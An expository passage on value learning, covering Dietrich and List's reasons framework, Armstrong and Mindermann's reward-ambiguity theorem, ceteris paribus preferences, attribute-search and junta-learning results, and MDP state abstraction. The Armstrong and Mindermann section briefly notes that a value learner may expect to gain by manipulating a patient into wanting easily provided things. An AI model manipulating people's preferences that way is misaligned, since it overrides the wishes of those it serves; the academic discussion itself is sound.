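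In practice the assistant can only change the patient's chances. Dietrich and List allow for this by letting options be lotteries, with properties such as "the expected welfare is 10". In the earlier example, honest advice had an expected utility of 0.76 and misleading advice 0.64. A theory could count only those expected utilities as relevant and reach the right verdict, but its list of relevant properties would no longer include "misled".

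Whether being misled is an option property or a relational property also depends on how the options are described. Suppose the option is to tell a patient, "Surgery is your only treatment." The sentence is misleading in a hospital that stocks a drug for her condition and true in one that has no alternative, so being misled depends on the context and is a relational property. If the option is the whole history, including the presence of the drug, being misled is an option property. Dietrich and List recommend including in the option everything that belongs to the consequences of choosing it, and putting everything else in the context. But philosophers disagree about whether deceiving someone is a consequence of an act or a feature of the act itself.

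### Recasting every theory as consequentialist

Consequentialists hold that an act is permissible if no available alternative has better consequences. Their opponents think some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences. In 1993 James Dreier gave a method for removing the disagreement, in which the consequentialist counts as a consequence whatever the rival theory counts as relevant. If it is wrong to break promises, "a promise has been broken" becomes a bad consequence of breaking one. Marius Baumann, in *Going Algorithmic*, takes Dreier's method as the start of the modern debate.

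Describing consequences in more detail is not always enough to represent a moral theory. In Dietrich and List's version of a case by Bernard Williams, a captain is about to kill ten innocent people and offers to spare nine if a passer-by, Jim, kills the other. If only deaths count, Jim should accept. Someone who thinks Jim must refuse could rank "Jim kills one" below "the captain kills ten", but by this ranking the captain should also kill ten people if that were the only way to stop Jim from killing one. Philosophers who use the recipe, called consequentialisers, therefore let the ranking depend on who is choosing. Dietrich and List instead use a relational property, "the chooser kills", which Jim's killing has when Jim is choosing but not when the captain is.

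Dreier and Douglas Portmore argue that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts. Campbell Brown denies this, and Dietrich and List agree with him as long as the options stay fixed. They call a theory consequentialist if only option properties ever matter. The rules about cake are not consequentialist in this sense, and letting the ranking vary with the chooser doesn't make them so, because whether a choice is polite depends on which other options are available.

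We can still redescribe the options by building the whole context into each. The cake example then has five options: x-in-K, y-in-K, z-in-K, y-in-K′ and z-in-K′. If we rank y-in-K, z-in-K and z-in-K′ equal first and the other two below them, we get every verdict right. We could do the same for a rule that required the biggest slice on Tuesdays and the smallest on other days. As with Herb's shares, no redescribed option appears in two contexts, so no two verdicts can conflict. But the ranking only lists the verdicts in another form. It doesn't cover a new choice, such as one between x and y, whereas the politeness rule selects y.

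Dietrich and List admit that their framework has a similar weakness. If "being option x in context K" may count as a relevant property, every rightness function fits the framework, however bizarre. A value learner therefore still needs a prior restriction on which properties are serious candidates, and the framework doesn't supply one.

If the list of candidate properties is sensible, a learner can use it to make predictions about new contexts, and Dietrich and List give rules for doing so. Suppose a learner has seen consultations only on Tuesdays, and the weekday is on its list. Their most cautious rule makes no prediction about Wednesdays, because no observed context shares that weekday. Their boldest rule ignores any context property that has not been observed to affect which other properties matter, so it treats Wednesdays like Tuesdays. They prove that the boldest rule's predictions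 are accurate if the explanation that fits the observed choices also holds in the new contexts and no further context property affects what matters. The learner can't tell from Tuesday data whether those conditions hold.

Even where the recipe works, philosophers disagree about what it establishes. Some conclude that everyone is already a consequentialist. Brown compares this to hiring someone to paint a red house blue and getting a blue copy built next door, which leaves the original red. He adds that if consequentialism could match any verdicts, it would be empty. Dreier thinks a theory and its consequentialist counterpart differ only in notation, like the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

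Baumann replies that moral theories also explain why acts are right, and that theories with the same verdicts can give conflicting explanations. He borrows an example from Schroeder. Frances Kamm grounds the ban on certain harms in people's inviolability, their status as beings whom others may not violate. Actions can violate people without changing that status, so a theory that assigns a bad value to violations leaves out her explanation. The method also works in reverse. A critic of consequentialism can copy all its verdicts into a list of commands and add that respect for humanity requires obeying them. If copying verdicts were enough to convert a theory, everyone would be both a consequentialist and a Kantian. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, considers it more important to ask whether we should recast theories this way than whether we can.

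### Theories that share every verdict

Different combinations of N and the weighing relation can produce the same R(K) in every context, so even a complete set of verdicts isn't enough to determine which properties matter. Dietrich and List compare this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's claim that different scientific theories can fit all the same observations.

One doctor thinks that only recovery matters, unless the patient has asked for the whole truth, in which case being misled matters too. For her, N(K) changes from patient to patient. A colleague thinks that three properties matter in every case: recovery, being misled, and having asked for the truth. When he weighs them, being misled makes an option worse if the patient asked and makes no difference if she didn't. The two doctors will never disagree about what to do. Dietrich and List prove that any theory that fits their format has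 a counterpart that gives the same verdicts but in which the same properties matter in every context. So we can't tell from verdicts alone whether what matters varies with the context. Verdicts can still rule out some explanations. For example, no theory that uses only option properties can produce the verdicts about cake.

A learner needs to know the reasons behind moral verdicts because it has only a sample of verdicts and must extrapolate to other choices. Suppose a hospital forbids its staff to mislead patients, and every piece of advice that people condemned in the sample was both misleading and against the rules. The learner might conclude that deception matters or that rule-breaking does. Both conclusions lead to the same verdicts until the hospital allows comforting lies.

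### Behaviour that fits any reward function

The verdicts so far have been free of mistakes, but people's behaviour is not. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this makes the problem much worse. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy specifying an action for every situation. The planner contains all of the person's biases and errors. The learner has to infer both the reward function and the planner from the policy, and for their theorem Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that it knows the policy completely.

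The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. Every reward function is therefore compatible with everything a person does.

If the patient always picks the honest adviser, each of three accounts predicts all of her choices. She may value honesty and choose well, she may value deception and always choose as badly as possible, or she may value nothing and act from habit.

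Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest account doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the reward function. The account on which she values honesty becomes the one on which she values deception if we reverse the sign of the reward function and have the planner reverse it back, so the two are about equally simple. The account based on habit is close to the simplest possible, since it needs only a copy of the policy and a reward of zero. A realistic account has to include much more, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The paper argues from psychology that realistic accounts are more complex. This is a conjecture, but the result about reversed signs doesn't depend on it.

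This ambiguity is more dangerous than the one about moral theories because it can change what the assistant does. The two doctors recommend the same treatment for different reasons, but an assistant that thinks the patient values deception and is bad at getting it will deceive her. If the assistant makes no assumptions about her errors, then whatever it does, its loss will be at least half the largest possible under some reward function it can't rule out.

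The same ambiguity arises when the assistant manipulates her. Suppose she declines surgery after honest advice but agrees to it after misleading advice. One account is that she acts rationally both times and the misleading advice changed what she wants. Another is that she wants the same thing throughout and the misleading advice made her act against it. Both accounts fit her behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an agent overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own policy serves that function badly. To apply this definition, the learner must already have chosen between the two accounts. The definition also has no natural zero, so an assistant that merely fails to make her perfectly rational counts as overriding her. And if the learner gives even a small probability to the first account, it may expect to gain by manipulating her into wanting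 things that are very easy to provide.

People regularly work out what others want, and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning values is hopeless. To do this, people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and a value learner needs some too, because it can't get them from observation alone.

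### What stated reasons could add

The obvious remedy is to ask the patient why she chose the honest adviser. When several explanations fit the same choices, Dietrich and List suggest using verbal reports or measurements of brain activity. They think people may know which properties they are attending to better than they know what drew their attention to them. The patient might correctly report that she was thinking only about recovery, without realising that a frightening brochure had made her stop considering honesty.

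Answering a question is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to her answers too. Someone who valued deception and always acted against her own interests would also say that she valued honesty. Stated reasons help only if the learner assumes that people usually give them sincerely and fairly accurately. This is a weaker assumption than that people choose well, but it isn't always true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

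How someone reaches a decision can also be evidence of their goals. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if he has the two remaining tens. She stays in. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, yet they lead to the same move. If we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, we could tell which goal she had. But we would first have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

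In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz doubts that the framework explains what reasons are. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea for the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. If we say that only the colour of the cup matters to her, we still predict her choice. Schwarz suggests defining the relevant properties as her reasons, but then we can't use them to explain what a reason is.

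Dietrich and List had already partly answered this objection. They recommend choosing properties that make an observable difference to choices, and small sets that stay stable across contexts. If she still takes the coffee when it comes in a blue cup, the cup's colour doesn't explain her choice. These criteria help us choose between explanations but don't define what makes one of them true, so the conceptual objection still stands. A value learner, however, may need only the criteria.

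Schwarz also objects that framing effects require properties finer than the outcomes, so that an outcome may no longer determine which properties it has. Dietrich and List allow such fine distinctions, treating "80% fat-free" and "20% fat" as different properties even though every food with one has the other. A food can then have both properties, while its label affects which of them a shopper considers.

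Schwarz's most useful argument for a value learner is that the framework covers only the things people ultimately care about, whereas the reasons they give are often facts about how to get them. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but most people care about staying dry, not about rain in itself. Similarly, the patient might say that she wants her operation on a Tuesday because her sister can drive her home that day. A learner that added every stated reason to N(K) would conclude that the weekday matters morally.

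## Testing one difference while holding the rest fixed

Past choices and stated reasons fit many explanations, but a learner that can ask questions can test a feature more directly. It can describe two histories that differ only in that feature and ask someone to judge both. If the verdicts differ, the feature must be responsible.

People rely on such comparisons in everyday talk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson once told his wife that a round table would be better for their living room than a square one. He explains in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences* (2001) that he meant a round table would be better than a square one of much the same height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table would be better than any square one. Philosophers call this an all-else-equal, or *ceteris paribus*, preference. To use it as a test, a learner has to know what "all else" includes.

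### What "all else" includes

Georg Henrik von Wright gave a formal rule for holding the rest fixed in *The Logic of Preference* (1963), one of the first works on preference logic. Under this rule, someone who prefers p to q must also prefer "p and r" to "q and r", and "p and not r" to "q and not r", for any r that appears in neither p nor q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) lists the rule as amplification.

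For the patient, "honest advice is better than misleading advice" means that honesty is better whether or not she recovers, whether or not she has surgery, and on every day of the week. Like the verdict about weekdays in the first section, it settles eight comparisons. The utilities used earlier satisfy this rule, because honesty adds 0.2 both when she recovers and when she stays ill. Recovery after misleading advice (0.8) still ranks above illness after honest advice (0.2), which is consistent with the rule because those histories also differ in recovery. In an example from *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009), someone prefers a raincoat to an umbrella, all else equal, but would rather have an umbrella and boots than a raincoat and no boots.

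Their logic makes "equal" precise by having us choose a set Γ of sentences to hold fixed. Two histories agree on Γ if they make exactly the same sentences in Γ true, and we compare only histories that agree on Γ. The idea of dividing possibilities into classes and comparing only within each class comes from the computer scientists Doyle and Wellman, in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (1994).

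These classes partition the histories. If Γ fixes surgery, recovery and the weekday, the sixteen histories fall into eight classes of two, and the members of each class differ only in whether the assistant misled the patient. If we drop surgery from Γ, there are four classes of four, and an honest history without surgery can be compared with a misleading history with surgery. If Γ is empty, every history can be compared with every other. If Γ fixes all four features, no history can be compared with another. Because Γ determines which histories can be compared, somebody has to choose it before the test can begin.

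Hansson had taken a different approach in *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996). He compares alternatives that only have to be complete for the context, not complete possible worlds. Each alternative must settle every question that any of the others settles. A "representation function" selects the pairs of alternatives that are relevant to comparing p with q. On his account, p is at least as good as q if, in every selected pair, the alternative with p is at least as good as the one with q. Hansson suggests basing the selection on how similar the alternatives are. The patient's two counterparts from the first section, one with surgery held fixed and one with surgery free to change, would come from two different representation functions, and the logic allows both.

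People may mean something weaker than any of this. Someone who says she prefers red wine to white may not be thinking of meals with fish. Van Benthem and colleagues call this reading "all else normal". It covers usual conditions and leaves unusual ones open, whereas "all else equal" covers both. A person who tells a learner that honest advice is better may be thinking only of routine appointments. If the learner takes her to mean "all else equal", it will also apply her preference to dying patients and emergencies. It can check whether she meant that by asking her about one of these cases.

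### Preferences that depend on another feature

Some people's preferences break the amplification rule even when stated precisely. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) attributes to Kant the view that it is better if a virtuous person is happy than unhappy, but better if a vicious person is unhappy. On this view, we can't say whether happiness is better, all else equal, until we know the person's character.

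Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, can represent such views. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues published a well-known study of them in 2004. Each feature is a node in a diagram, and an arrow from one feature to another means that preferences about the second depend on the value of the first. Each feature also has a table that ranks its values for each combination of values of the features with arrows into it. Each line is an all-else-equal preference that ranks any two outcomes that fit the line's conditions and differ only in that feature.

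For Kant's view, an arrow runs from character to happiness. The happiness table ranks happy above unhappy for the virtuous and unhappy above happy for the vicious. If we add that virtue is better than vice, these three comparisons rank all four outcomes from best to worst: virtuous and happy, virtuous and unhappy, vicious and unhappy, vicious and happy.

The format requires far fewer questions when few features interact. Ten yes/no features have 1,024 combinations, but if each feature depends on at most two others, the tables need at most 10 × 4 = 40 lines. In exchange, the format can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Suppose a network contains recovery and honesty with no arrow between them. It ranks recovery with honesty first and illness with deception last, but it can't rank recovery with deception against illness with honesty, because those outcomes differ in both features and the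 tables don't record how much of one is worth how much of the other.

Using a CP-net also requires deciding in advance which features matter, which is what the learner is trying to find out. The designer chooses which features get a node, and each node's table strictly ranks the values of its feature, so every feature with a node matters.

### Ten questions for a thousand attributes

All-else-equal comparisons can also identify which features are relevant. Suppose a person judges history A acceptable and history B unacceptable, and the two differ in 1,000 attributes. Testing the attributes separately could take 1,000 questions, so the learner instead describes a mixed history that has B's values for 500 of those attributes and A's for the rest. If the person finds the mixture acceptable, the learner keeps the mixture and B. If she finds it unacceptable, the learner keeps A and the mixture.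 Either way, the two remaining histories have different verdicts but differ in only 500 attributes.

Each answer halves the number of differences, from 1,000 to 500, 250, 125 and so on. Because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten questions are enough to leave two histories that differ in a single attribute and have different verdicts, so that attribute matters. A million attributes would take 20 questions.

Learning theorists have used this method for decades. Blum, Hellerstein and Littlestone (1991) studied the general problem in *Learning in the Presence of Finitely or Infinitely Many Irrelevant Attributes*. Feldman (2007) reports in *Attribute-Efficient and Non-adaptive Learning of Parities and DNF Expressions* that they first identify all the relevant attributes and then run a simple learning algorithm on those alone. He adds that each method for identifying these attributes depends on a halving search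 between an example that passes and one that fails. If five attributes out of 1,000 matter, five searches take about 50 questions, plus the questions needed to find a suitable pair of histories for each search.

The procedure assumes the answers are reliable. If each is right 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. After a wrong answer, the search may continue among attributes that don't matter, in which case it will still name one of them. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises the chance to about 93 per cent if the mistakes are independent. But someone misled by a particular wording will probably make the same mistake each time. Learning theorists call this persistent noise. Feldman notes that it behaves like ordinary random noise as long as the learner never asks about the same case twice, so varying the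 case works better than repeating the question.

The mixed histories must also be possible, and people must be able to understand them. If the patient is a child in A and a retired surgeon in B, the mixture may be an eight-year-old with forty years' experience as a surgeon, and people's judgments of that case would be of little use. One remedy is to move related attributes together. *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2019) runs its halving search over blocks of variables. With 1,000 attributes in 32 blocks, the learner can find a block that matters in five questions. Age and career can then stay in one block, though the learner finds out only that something in the block made the difference. Grouping attributes doesn't determine what to hold fixed when one feature causes another. If people can't judge the mixtures at all, the learner may have to use other evidence, such as how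 similar two real histories seem to them.

### When the learner cannot choose the cases

A learner that only observes can't construct mixed histories and has to use whatever cases it encounters, which makes finding the relevant features far harder. Theorists study this problem with rules called k-juntas, which depend on only k out of n yes/no features. The learner sees random cases with their verdicts and has to predict the verdicts on new ones without being told which k features matter.

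The obvious method is to try every set of k features and check whether some rule using only those features fits the data. For five relevant features out of 1,000, there are about 8.25 trillion sets, and the difficulty is the time needed to search them. A shortage of data isn't the problem, since naming the five features and filling in their truth table takes only about 75 bits of information.

A learner can find some rules by checking separately how each feature correlates with the verdict. If misleading someone can only make a verdict worse, for example, cases that involve it will get worse verdicts on average. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that this makes such rules easy to learn from uniformly random cases when only a few features matter. But suppose people approve when someone is virtuous and happy or vicious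 and unhappy, and disapprove otherwise. If half the people in the data are virtuous, and half of each group are happy, people approve of half the happy cases and half the unhappy ones. Happiness and virtue each look irrelevant on their own, even though the two together predict the verdict.

When the cases are uniformly random, exhaustive search takes time of roughly nᵏ. Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio reduced this to about n^(0.7k), and Gregory Valiant later reduced it to about n^(0.6k). *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) still gives these figures as the state of the art. For n = 1,000 and k = 5, ignoring constant factors, the number of steps falls from 10¹⁵ to about 3 × 10¹⁰ and then to 10⁹. But k, the number of relevant features, is still in the exponent of n. A learner that can choose its questions avoids this. The method in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*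 (2017) takes time polynomial in n and 2ᵏ, so each additional relevant feature multiplies the work by a constant rather than a power of n.

*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, November 2026) shows that if learning with errors, a problem behind much of modern cryptography, takes exponential time to solve, then no passive learner can learn rules in which about log n of the n features are relevant much faster than by exhaustive search. The result is for learners whose cases may come from any source, not just a uniformly random one.

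The proof turns an encryption scheme into a learning problem. Anyone with the public key can encrypt random bits and expand each encrypted message into a long list of attributes, with the original bit as the verdict. Decryption needs only a few of those attributes, and the secret key determines which. A learner that could predict the verdicts would therefore have broken the encryption.

Nobody has found an algorithm for the uniformly random version that removes k from the exponent, and Vardi lists a matching proof of hardness as an open question. Human moral judgements are not uniformly random, so the new result is closer to a value learner's situation. But it concerns the worst source of cases, so it rules out only a fast method that works on every source. A fast method could still exist for the records of a particular hospital.

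### Smith and Jones

Moral philosophers used the one-difference test long before anyone proposed it for machines. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) used it against the doctrine that a doctor may sometimes let a patient die but may never kill one. The doctrine seems to depend on the idea that killing is in itself worse than letting die.

Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. He drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he enters the bathroom his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands ready to push the boy under, finds he doesn't need to, and watches him drown. Rachels thinks neither man behaved better and concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die does not matter morally.

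He insists that the two cases be alike in every other respect, because ordinary cases of killing and letting die also differ in other ways. Most of the killings people hear about are murders for gain, while most of the cases of letting die involve humane doctors. Someone who learned only from those cases could easily attribute to the killing a moral difference that the motive explains. Pairs of real hospital cases would be no better matched, since a patient whose doctor withholds treatment may suffer longer than one who receives a lethal injection.

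Rachels then applies the result to doctors, reasoning that if killing is no worse than letting die in the bathroom, it is no worse in the hospital. Shelly Kagan's 1988 paper *The additive fallacy* calls this kind of step a mistake. As Brown explains the objection, such arguments assume, without saying so, that a factor contributes the same amount of value wherever it occurs. Without that assumption, a factor could make no difference in one pair of cases and be decisive in another. Perhaps killing is worse than letting die only when the agent means well, so it is no worse when the motive is as bad as Smith's.

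Rachels also judges the hospital pair directly. He says that a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for humane reasons. But his opponents reject that verdict, and if the factors interact, the bathroom cases give them no reason to change their minds.

### A feature that matters in only one row

The patient's case shows how the test goes wrong. Suppose someone gives these verdicts:

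| | Honest assistant | Misleading assistant |
|---|---|---|
| She recovers | acceptable | acceptable |
| She stays ill | acceptable | wrong |

A learner that tests honesty only among patients who recover will find no difference in the verdict and may conclude that misleading them doesn't matter. If it starts from the honest recovery and changes each feature separately, neither change will affect the verdict, so it may drop both features, even though changing both makes an acceptable history wrong. The halving search avoids this mistake because it starts from two histories with different verdicts. It will find one of the two features, but which one depends on the order in which it changes them.

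The learner learns more from the test when the verdict changes, because that shows the feature matters in at least one setting. An unchanged verdict shows only that the feature made no difference in the setting tested.

If Dancy's holism about reasons is right, this is normal in morality, and a consideration that favours an act in one situation may count against it in another. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy discusses an example from Derek Parfit in which a well-off population becomes unequal because people are added whose lives are worth living but less good. No one already there is affected. Parfit calls the inequality a bad feature, but denies that inequality produced in this way makes the outcome worse. If he is right, testing the effect of inequality by taking from some people would not show how it affects an outcome when it comes from adding people.

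Defenders of additive reasons reply that the apparent interactions come from a poor choice of features. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, considers a runner for whom heat alone or rain alone is a reason to stay at home, while the two together are not so bad. Suppose each factor counts as +1 when present and −1 when absent, heat and rain have weights a and b, and she runs if the weighted total is at least zero. She should stay in when there is only heat, so a − b < 0, and when there is only rain, so b − a < 0. Adding these inequalities gives 0 < 0, so no weights work.

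Roger Crisp and others would say that heat and rain are only derivative reasons. The ultimate reason might be how uncomfortable the run would be, and its weight may simply add to that of other reasons. Keeling accepts that this reply is not obviously ad hoc, but he argues that the model still fails because, with a fixed threshold, no version of it can fit both cases that require two factors together and cases in which either is enough. Even if the reply is right, a value learner can't yet use it, because the test would work only with the right features, and the learner is running the test to find them.

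Brown defends additivity in another way, by correcting its simple version, on which the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of Y. The simple version counts any overlap between X and Y twice. If Y is X itself, the value of X must equal twice the value of X, so everything has a value of zero, which is absurd. Brown's corrected version adds to the value of X only the value of the part of "X and Y" that does not overlap with X, which is "not X, or Y". This is compatible with Kant's view, since happiness then corresponds to different parts for the virtuous and for the vicious. But the corrected version places almost no constraint on the values of whole histories, so only the simple version would support the step from the bathroom to the hospital.

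### Extra questions that expose an interaction

With two features, the extra question repeats the honesty test with a patient who stays ill, which is the bottom row of the table. The learner should also ask which of the two recoveries is better before treating the result as proof of an interaction. Suppose the person uses the earlier utilities of 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 and calls anything above 0.1 acceptable. She will give exactly the verdicts in the table, even though misleading the patient lowers utility by 0.2 in both rows. If she says the honest recovery is better, then honesty mattered in that row too, but its effect was too small to change her verdict. Rachels avoids this problem by asking whether either man behaved better, instead of whether each acted wrongly.

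When many features might matter, the learner can't repeat every test in every setting, so it can look for two histories that agree on all the relevant features found so far but get different verdicts. Another halving search between them will reveal a feature it has missed.

Random pairs are enough if few features matter. Suppose five features matter and can vary freely. If the learner is missing any of them, each random pair that agrees on the features already found has at least a 1 in 32 chance of getting different verdicts. The chance that 150 such pairs all get matching verdicts is then below 1 per cent, so 300 reliable answers, two per pair, would be good evidence that the list is complete. If 20 features matter, that minimum chance falls to about one in a million per pair, and no person could answer enough questions to rule out a missing feature this way.

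## State abstraction: grouping situations that are equivalent for a known goal

If an agent's goal is already given as a reward function, the agent can calculate which differences between situations matter, without anyone having to tell it. A difference that affects neither its rewards nor its chances of later rewards can't change what it should do, so it can group situations that differ only in that way. Computer scientists call this grouping state abstraction, and they can prove when it is safe. A value learner can't use their proofs directly because it is still trying to learn the reward function.

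### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that makes a series of decisions. It has a set of states and a set of actions. A transition function P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and a reward function R gives a number for each action in each state. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the next step is worth 0.9 now. "Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

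To find the best policy, we use Q*(s, a), the expected discounted total of rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum is over all next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q*.

A state abstraction is a map φ from states to groups. If φ(s) = φ(t), an agent that sees only the groups must act the same way in s and t. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use a three-by-three grid in which an agent earns 1 for entering the right-hand column. The agent's row doesn't affect its reward, so φ can merge the cells of each column, leaving three groups. An agent that starts in the left-hand column and moves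 right, down and right again earns 0, 0 and 1 in both the full grid and the three-group version.

### Five definitions of equivalence

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorted the existing methods into five types. The results in the table below come from *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman), a paper on reusing abstractions. Planning here means computing the best policy over the groups from a known model. Q-learning starts without a model and repeatedly adjusts its estimate of each Q* towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next group.

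| Grouping | What merged states must share | Does planning find the best policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance, or bisimulation | For every action, the immediate reward and the chance of reaching each group | Yes | Yes |
| Qπ-irrelevance | The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Q*-irrelevance | The value of every action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes | Yes |
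| a*-irrelevance | The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though its estimates may never settle |
| π*-irrelevance, or policy-irrelevance | The best action | Not always | Not always |

Bisimulation is the strictest of the five. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces it to Kemeny and Snell's 1960 work on when one can group the states of a random process and still have a Markov process. The definition refers to the groups themselves, so we have to check a whole partition at once rather than one pair of states at a time. In an example from *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020), a bisimulation groups views of a room by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, regardless of the wallpaper.

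The requirements mostly get weaker down the table, so the groups can get larger. However, Qπ-irrelevance is sure to be weaker than bisimulation only for policies that treat merged states alike, because bisimilar states can have different values under other policies. For example, a policy could treat patients differently according to the wallpaper, and two states that differ only in wallpaper might then have different values.

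An example shows how the definitions differ. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose an assistant can recommend treatment or waiting to each of four patients. Each patient is a state, and the case ends after the recommendation, except that treating Bea sends her to a ward.

| Patient | Reward for treating | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bea | 0, then 1 on the ward for continuing her care or 0 for discharging her | 0 |
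| Cora | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Dina | 0.6 | 0 |

A patient who is just like Ada but arrives on a Wednesday belongs in Ada's group under all five definitions. Bisimulation separates Bea from Ada because treating Bea earns no immediate reward. Qπ-irrelevance also separates them if the policy π discharges everyone on the ward, because treating Bea is then worth 0. But an optimal agent would continue Bea's care, so Q*(Bea, treat) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the same as for Ada. Waiting is worth 0 for both, so Q*-irrelevance groups them together.

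Cora can be grouped with Ada only under the last two definitions, because waiting has a different value for her. If the assistant merges them, its estimate of the value of waiting will drift between 0 and 0.5 depending on which of the two it has seen more often. This doesn't harm its decisions, since treatment is worth 0.9 for both.

Only policy-irrelevance allows Dina's state to be merged with Ada's, and merging them can do harm. Suppose the assistant must first choose between a referral that leads to Ada's state and closing the case for a guaranteed reward of 0.7. The referral is better, since it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But if the assistant merges the two states and weights them equally, it values the merged state at 0.75 and the referral at 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. It then closes the case, even though it would have chosen the right action for either patient.

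Walsh and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid world with four features: the agent's two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Q*-irrelevance kept the coordinates and the colour, a*-irrelevance kept only the coordinates, and policy-irrelevance kept a single coordinate, which was too little for planning. Larger groups are also harder to find. We can check bisimulation from the rewards and transition probabilities alone, but we usually have to solve the original problem before we can apply the last three definitions. That is only worthwhile if we can reuse the groups on later problems.

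### Nearly equivalent states

Real situations are rarely exactly equivalent, so *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) lets an agent merge states if their Q* values differ by at most ε for every action. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, the best policy for the merged states loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² compared with the best policy overall. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 2, out of a largest possible total reward of 1/(1 − γ) = 10. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the limit is 200, which guarantees nothing because no policy can earn more than 100.

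For approximate bisimulation, in which rewards and transition probabilities may each differ by up to ε, the limit is

2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³

where |S| is the number of states. With 100 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 1,800, again out of 10. To guarantee a loss below 1, ε would have to be about 0.000005. These are worst cases, and the paper's simulated tasks became smaller with only a limited loss. But the tolerance applies to every small difference, so if a reward function gives honesty a value of 0.005, an agent with ε = 0.01 may ignore it.

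Grouping states that are only approximately equivalent can also make the process over the groups non-Markov. If two merged states lead to slightly different places, the agent's earlier moves contain information about which of the two it is in. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, warn that an agent that ignores this can end up with a policy far from optimal. They also report that grouping helps most when data are scarce, and that an agent with plenty of data does better with the full model.

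Weighting differences by how often the agent encounters them can produce larger groups. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this and obtains much smaller problems, but the groups depend on the agent's policy. In one example, an endless chain of states collapses into a single group for an agent that always moves right, but not for one that always moves left. An assistant that has never misled anyone would give almost no weight to the states that follow misleading advice. It could merge them with states that follow honest advice with almost no measured error, but it would have no record of the difference if its policy changed.

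### Learning the groups from data

An agent that works from camera images can't list its states, so researchers train neural networks to do the grouping. Many of these methods replace the yes/no question of whether two states are bisimilar with a distance between them. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) gives a common version for an agent with a fixed policy:

d(s, t) = c₁ |r(s) − r(t)| + c₂ W(P(s), P(t))

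Here r is the expected immediate reward, c₁ and c₂ are weights, and W measures how far probability must move to turn the next-state distribution of s into that of t, with distance measured by d itself. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the network until the distances between lists match d. Deep Bisimulation for Control (Zhang et al., 2021) is a well-known method of this kind.

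These networks often ignore distractions, but the distance may not be the reason. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five such methods across 370 task configurations with various kinds of added noise. Training the network on the distance alone gave only a marginal benefit. On tasks without images, much of the best method's success came from two other components, predicting its own next representation and rescaling its features.

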